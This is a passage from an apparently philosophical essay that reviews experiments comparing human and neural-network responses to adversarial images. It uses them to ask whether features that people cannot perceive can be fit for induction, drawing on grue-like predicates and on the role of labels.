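| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

The difference between the two measures is greatest with 48 labels. A participant who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as doing better than chance, and people guessing without seeing the images would have scored about 45 percent by this measure. None of the 335 participants in two such experiments matched the network on half the images.

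Dujmović and colleagues also ran experiments, which suggest that people often guess from a colour or an outline. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network had labelled it a volcano. When the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve equally well, people had little basis for choosing among them. Across ten images with alternatives of this kind, people chose the network's label 28.5 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8 percent of the time. Another experiment showed that networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people. On images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, two networks gave the same label more than 90 percent of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10 percent of the time.

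Most of these images contain patterns that anyone can see, so they are weak evidence about the faint features in ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They think the limits of eyesight and screens may explain this, since such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main difference, because networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes easily.

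Zhou and Firestone add that people distinguish what something looks like from what it looks to be. A cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A classifier that must output one of its labels cannot indicate this difference, so its answer "bagel" may not be as far from human judgment as it seems.

### Being influenced without noticing

People might fail to notice a pattern and still respond to it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed image alterations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring in the human eye. The alterations changed each pixel value by up to 32 levels. People could see these changes, but with enough time they would normally still recognise the original object.

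In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the experimenters turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. Each participant could do the task with up to three pairs of classes, which gave 91 comparisons between upright and inverted alterations. In 61 of these, the participant was less accurate with the upright one. When the picture showed neither class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people chose the attacker's class more than half the time. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the overall loss of accuracy at about 10 percent.

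Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data and estimate that the upright alterations caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the inverted ones. They then removed the time limit and reduced the largest permitted change to between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, a truck.

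At 2 levels, people chose the version that the attacker intended 52 percent of the time. A network that had played no part in designing the alterations did so 85.3 percent of the time. If we assume that an observer either detects the signal or guesses, people detected it on 4 percent of trials and the network on about 71 percent. The human effect was reliable but very small. People made few mistakes when asked to name what an altered picture showed, even at 16 levels.

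Changes that researchers had presumed too small to affect people can have much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, limited the total change to the equivalent of about 20 levels per pixel value if spread evenly. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of nine animal classes. Alterations designed with an ordinary network barely affected their answers, but those designed with a network trained to resist attacks changed about 90 percent of them. These alterations could also steer 60 percent of answers to a class chosen in advance, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing.

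Even the features that people use to recognise animals are therefore non-robust by the formal definition if the attacker may make changes of this size. Size is also a poor measure of a change's effect on people, because changes of equal size in different directions had very different effects.

So changes of one or two levels are "imperceptible" in the sense that people rarely notice them and almost always give the same label, but the changes still have some influence on human judgment.

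### Concepts that people do not use

Even if people cannot see what a network responds to, the network might still organise images by concepts that people have. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) concludes from the evidence that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago.

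To look for a human concept such as red in a network, researchers can collect pictures with and without it and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. They then test whether moving a picture's numbers in that direction changes the label the network gives it. They found that an ImageNet classifier uses red to recognise fire engines. But the method needs pictures that people have sorted by concept, so it cannot reveal concepts that nobody has. For those concepts, Freiesleben relies on adversarial examples and the relabelling experiments.

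He is more sceptical that networks store human concepts in single units. To count as storing a concept, a unit must respond to instances of it, and removing the unit must take away the network's ability to use the concept. In one network, researchers linked up to 37 units to aeroplanes. In a related study, removing units that seemed to represent a concept reduced accuracy on the affected class by only about 8 percent on average. A network may therefore use a human concept without any single part corresponding to it.

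Freiesleben speculates that people use only a small fraction of the concepts that would be useful. This is plausible but hard to test, because any useful feature has endless slight variants that are nearly as useful, and it is unclear which of them count as separate concepts.

His definition also lets the boundary between human and non-human concepts move. Suppose an engineer measures the texture *f*, names it and discusses it with colleagues. The texture is now a human concept, but it predicts the label "dog" no better than before on photographs from the next phone. Having a human concept of a feature therefore cannot be part of what makes the feature reliable.

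### Seven criteria and five cases

The main accounts of fitness for induction suggest at least seven criteria. The table applies them to green, grue, the average of 10,000 numbers, a containment (a useful, robust pattern mixed with a useless, fragile one), and an ultraviolet colour that only animals with four types of colour-detecting cell can see.

| Criterion | Green | Grue | Average | Containment | Ultraviolet colour | Where a choice enters |
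|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Fit | Unfit | Undecided | Undecided | Fit, by inheritance | Language |
| Evolved similarity | Fit | Unfit | No support | No support | Fit for birds | Whose senses count |
| Causal mechanism | Fit | Unfit | Depends on the cause | Only the robust part | Fit | The label to explain |
| Service to many inquirers | Fit | Excluded in advance | Depends on the cause | Unfit | Fit | Aims, and whose aims |
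| Short description | Fit | Unfit | Fit | Worse than the robust part | Fit | Language |
| Agreement among learners | Fit | Fit | Fit, with similar data | Probably unfit | Fit, with suitable sensors | Learners and data |
| Range of conditions | Fit | Fit before *t* | Fit while the noise stays independent | Worse than the robust part | Fit in daylight | Range and label |

The case against grue is weaker than it looks, because entrenchment, short description and Franklin-Hall's account all depend on which predicates or features one starts from. Appealing to causal mechanisms has the same problem. Traces of chromium usually make emeralds green, but a grue speaker could suppose that chromium will have a different effect on stones first examined after *t*.

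The average and the ultraviolet colour are better tests of whether human perception matters. Evolved similarity is the only one of the seven criteria on which the average lacks support simply because nobody can see it. Entrenchment doesn't settle whether the average is fit for induction, because people have no record of using it. The other five criteria depend on the average's cause, formula or performance. A biologist with an ultraviolet camera could apply all five to the colour of a feather.

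Agreement among learners may favour features that are meaningful to people, but the following study does not show that it would do so without human data. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to human brain scans to predict how strongly parts of the visual brain respond to pictures. The ordinary networks predicted about equally well, but a tiny alteration to a picture that greatly changed one network's prediction often had little effect on another's. Alterations designed with networks trained against attacks more reliably affected other networks' predictions, and people could interpret the changes. A rule that trusted only shared features would thus have favoured features meaningful to people without asking anyone what they saw, but it would still have depended on human perception through the brain scans.

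Franklin-Hall distinguishes two ways in which a theory of kinds can depend on people. The theory may mention people, as Goodman's does when it refers to past predictions. Or it may mention only the world but be correct only because of human concepts or aims. We can read Boyd's account in the second way, since someone may accept it because clusters of properties suit the explanations that scientists happen to want. So even if a criterion never mentions people, the choice of that criterion may still depend on them.

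### Whether a human element must remain

It seems that fitness for induction cannot be defined without a human element. A definition has to specify what a feature is supposed to predict, because *f* may be a good sign of the phone and a bad sign of dogs. It also has to specify a range of conditions, because hardly any feature works everywhere. Then it must exclude grue-like choices of both, such as the label "dog if someone examines the picture before *t*, and otherwise cat". No observation before *t* excludes these. A rule might do so, for instance by requiring simplicity, but any such rule has to start from some predicates, and a grue speaker can apply it to hers. The definition therefore gives the intended answers only to those who already share a starting point, and people share theirs because they have similar senses, languages and histories.

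This is a strong argument, and it applies to all seven criteria. The best reply is that a criterion can depend on a purpose without depending on perception. Franklin-Hall mentions that animals of different species living in the same place can have more similar tooth wear than members of one species. A scientist who studies diet might sort the animals by wear, and one who studies inheritance would sort them by species. Their aims determine which grouping they need, but how well tooth wear predicts diet does not depend on anyone's aims or on whether the wear is visible without a microscope.

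The purpose need not be human either. An ultraviolet pattern may predict which male a female bird will choose, whether or not any person is interested.

Labels are the place where human perception most obviously enters the study of image classifiers, and there it is often possible to remove it. Suppose doctors judge by eye which scans show early signs of a disease, and are wrong about 5 percent of them. An invisible feature is wrong about only 1 percent, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. If we use the doctors' judgments as labels, the feature scores

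$$0.99\times0.95+0.01\times0.05=0.941,$$

or 94.1 percent, while a program that copies the doctors scores 100 percent. If the hospital instead waits two years and uses the patients' actual outcomes as labels, the feature scores 99 percent and the program 95 percent. Labels based on human perception made the better predictor look worse. People still have to read the final results, but nobody has to see the feature.

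A standard independent of human judgment is not always available. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that an altered photograph still belonged to its original class because an unhurried person would say it did. They acknowledge that experiments to fool people with unlimited time would need a better way to establish the correct class than having someone look at the photograph.

The reply shows that a feature can be fit for induction even if people can neither perceive it nor find it natural. But induction still needs a starting point, since someone must choose "becomes ill within two years" over a grue-like alternative that agrees with it on every past patient. Any learner, including a bird, a network or a scientist with entirely different senses, must treat some cases as alike before learning anything from them. Human inquirers start from human predicates because those are the ones they have,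 and they may later replace most of them.

### Prediction without understanding

If features that nobody can perceive are fit for induction, science could predict things that scientists do not understand. Buckner points out that some philosophers consider a feeling of understanding essential to a successful explanation. People who could never grasp the features might never have that feeling, however accurate the predictions were. He asks whether science would then be making progress. He also sees little reason to expect that evolution equipped human minds for subjects like quantum physics or protein folding, so refusing to use features that people cannot perceive might mean giving up on some subjects.

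The feeling is a poor guide, since astronomers presumably had it about epicycles. Explanations have other virtues, such as precision, accuracy, fit with other theories and independence from background conditions. A theory that used an invisible feature could have all of these. For example, biologists can explain the role of ultraviolet plumage in mating although they cannot see ultraviolet light.

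Knowing why a feature works is a different kind of understanding, and it does matter for induction. It often helps people anticipate the conditions under which the feature will fail, though it does not make the feature projectible.

If the causes are too complicated for anyone to follow, people can still test a feature in each new setting before they rely on it. A hospital could try a classifier on a random sample of scans from its own machine and compare the answers with what later happened to the patients. But if the hospital didn't know why the classifier works, it would need to repeat the test whenever it replaced the scanner, and it might not recognise other changes that required a new test.
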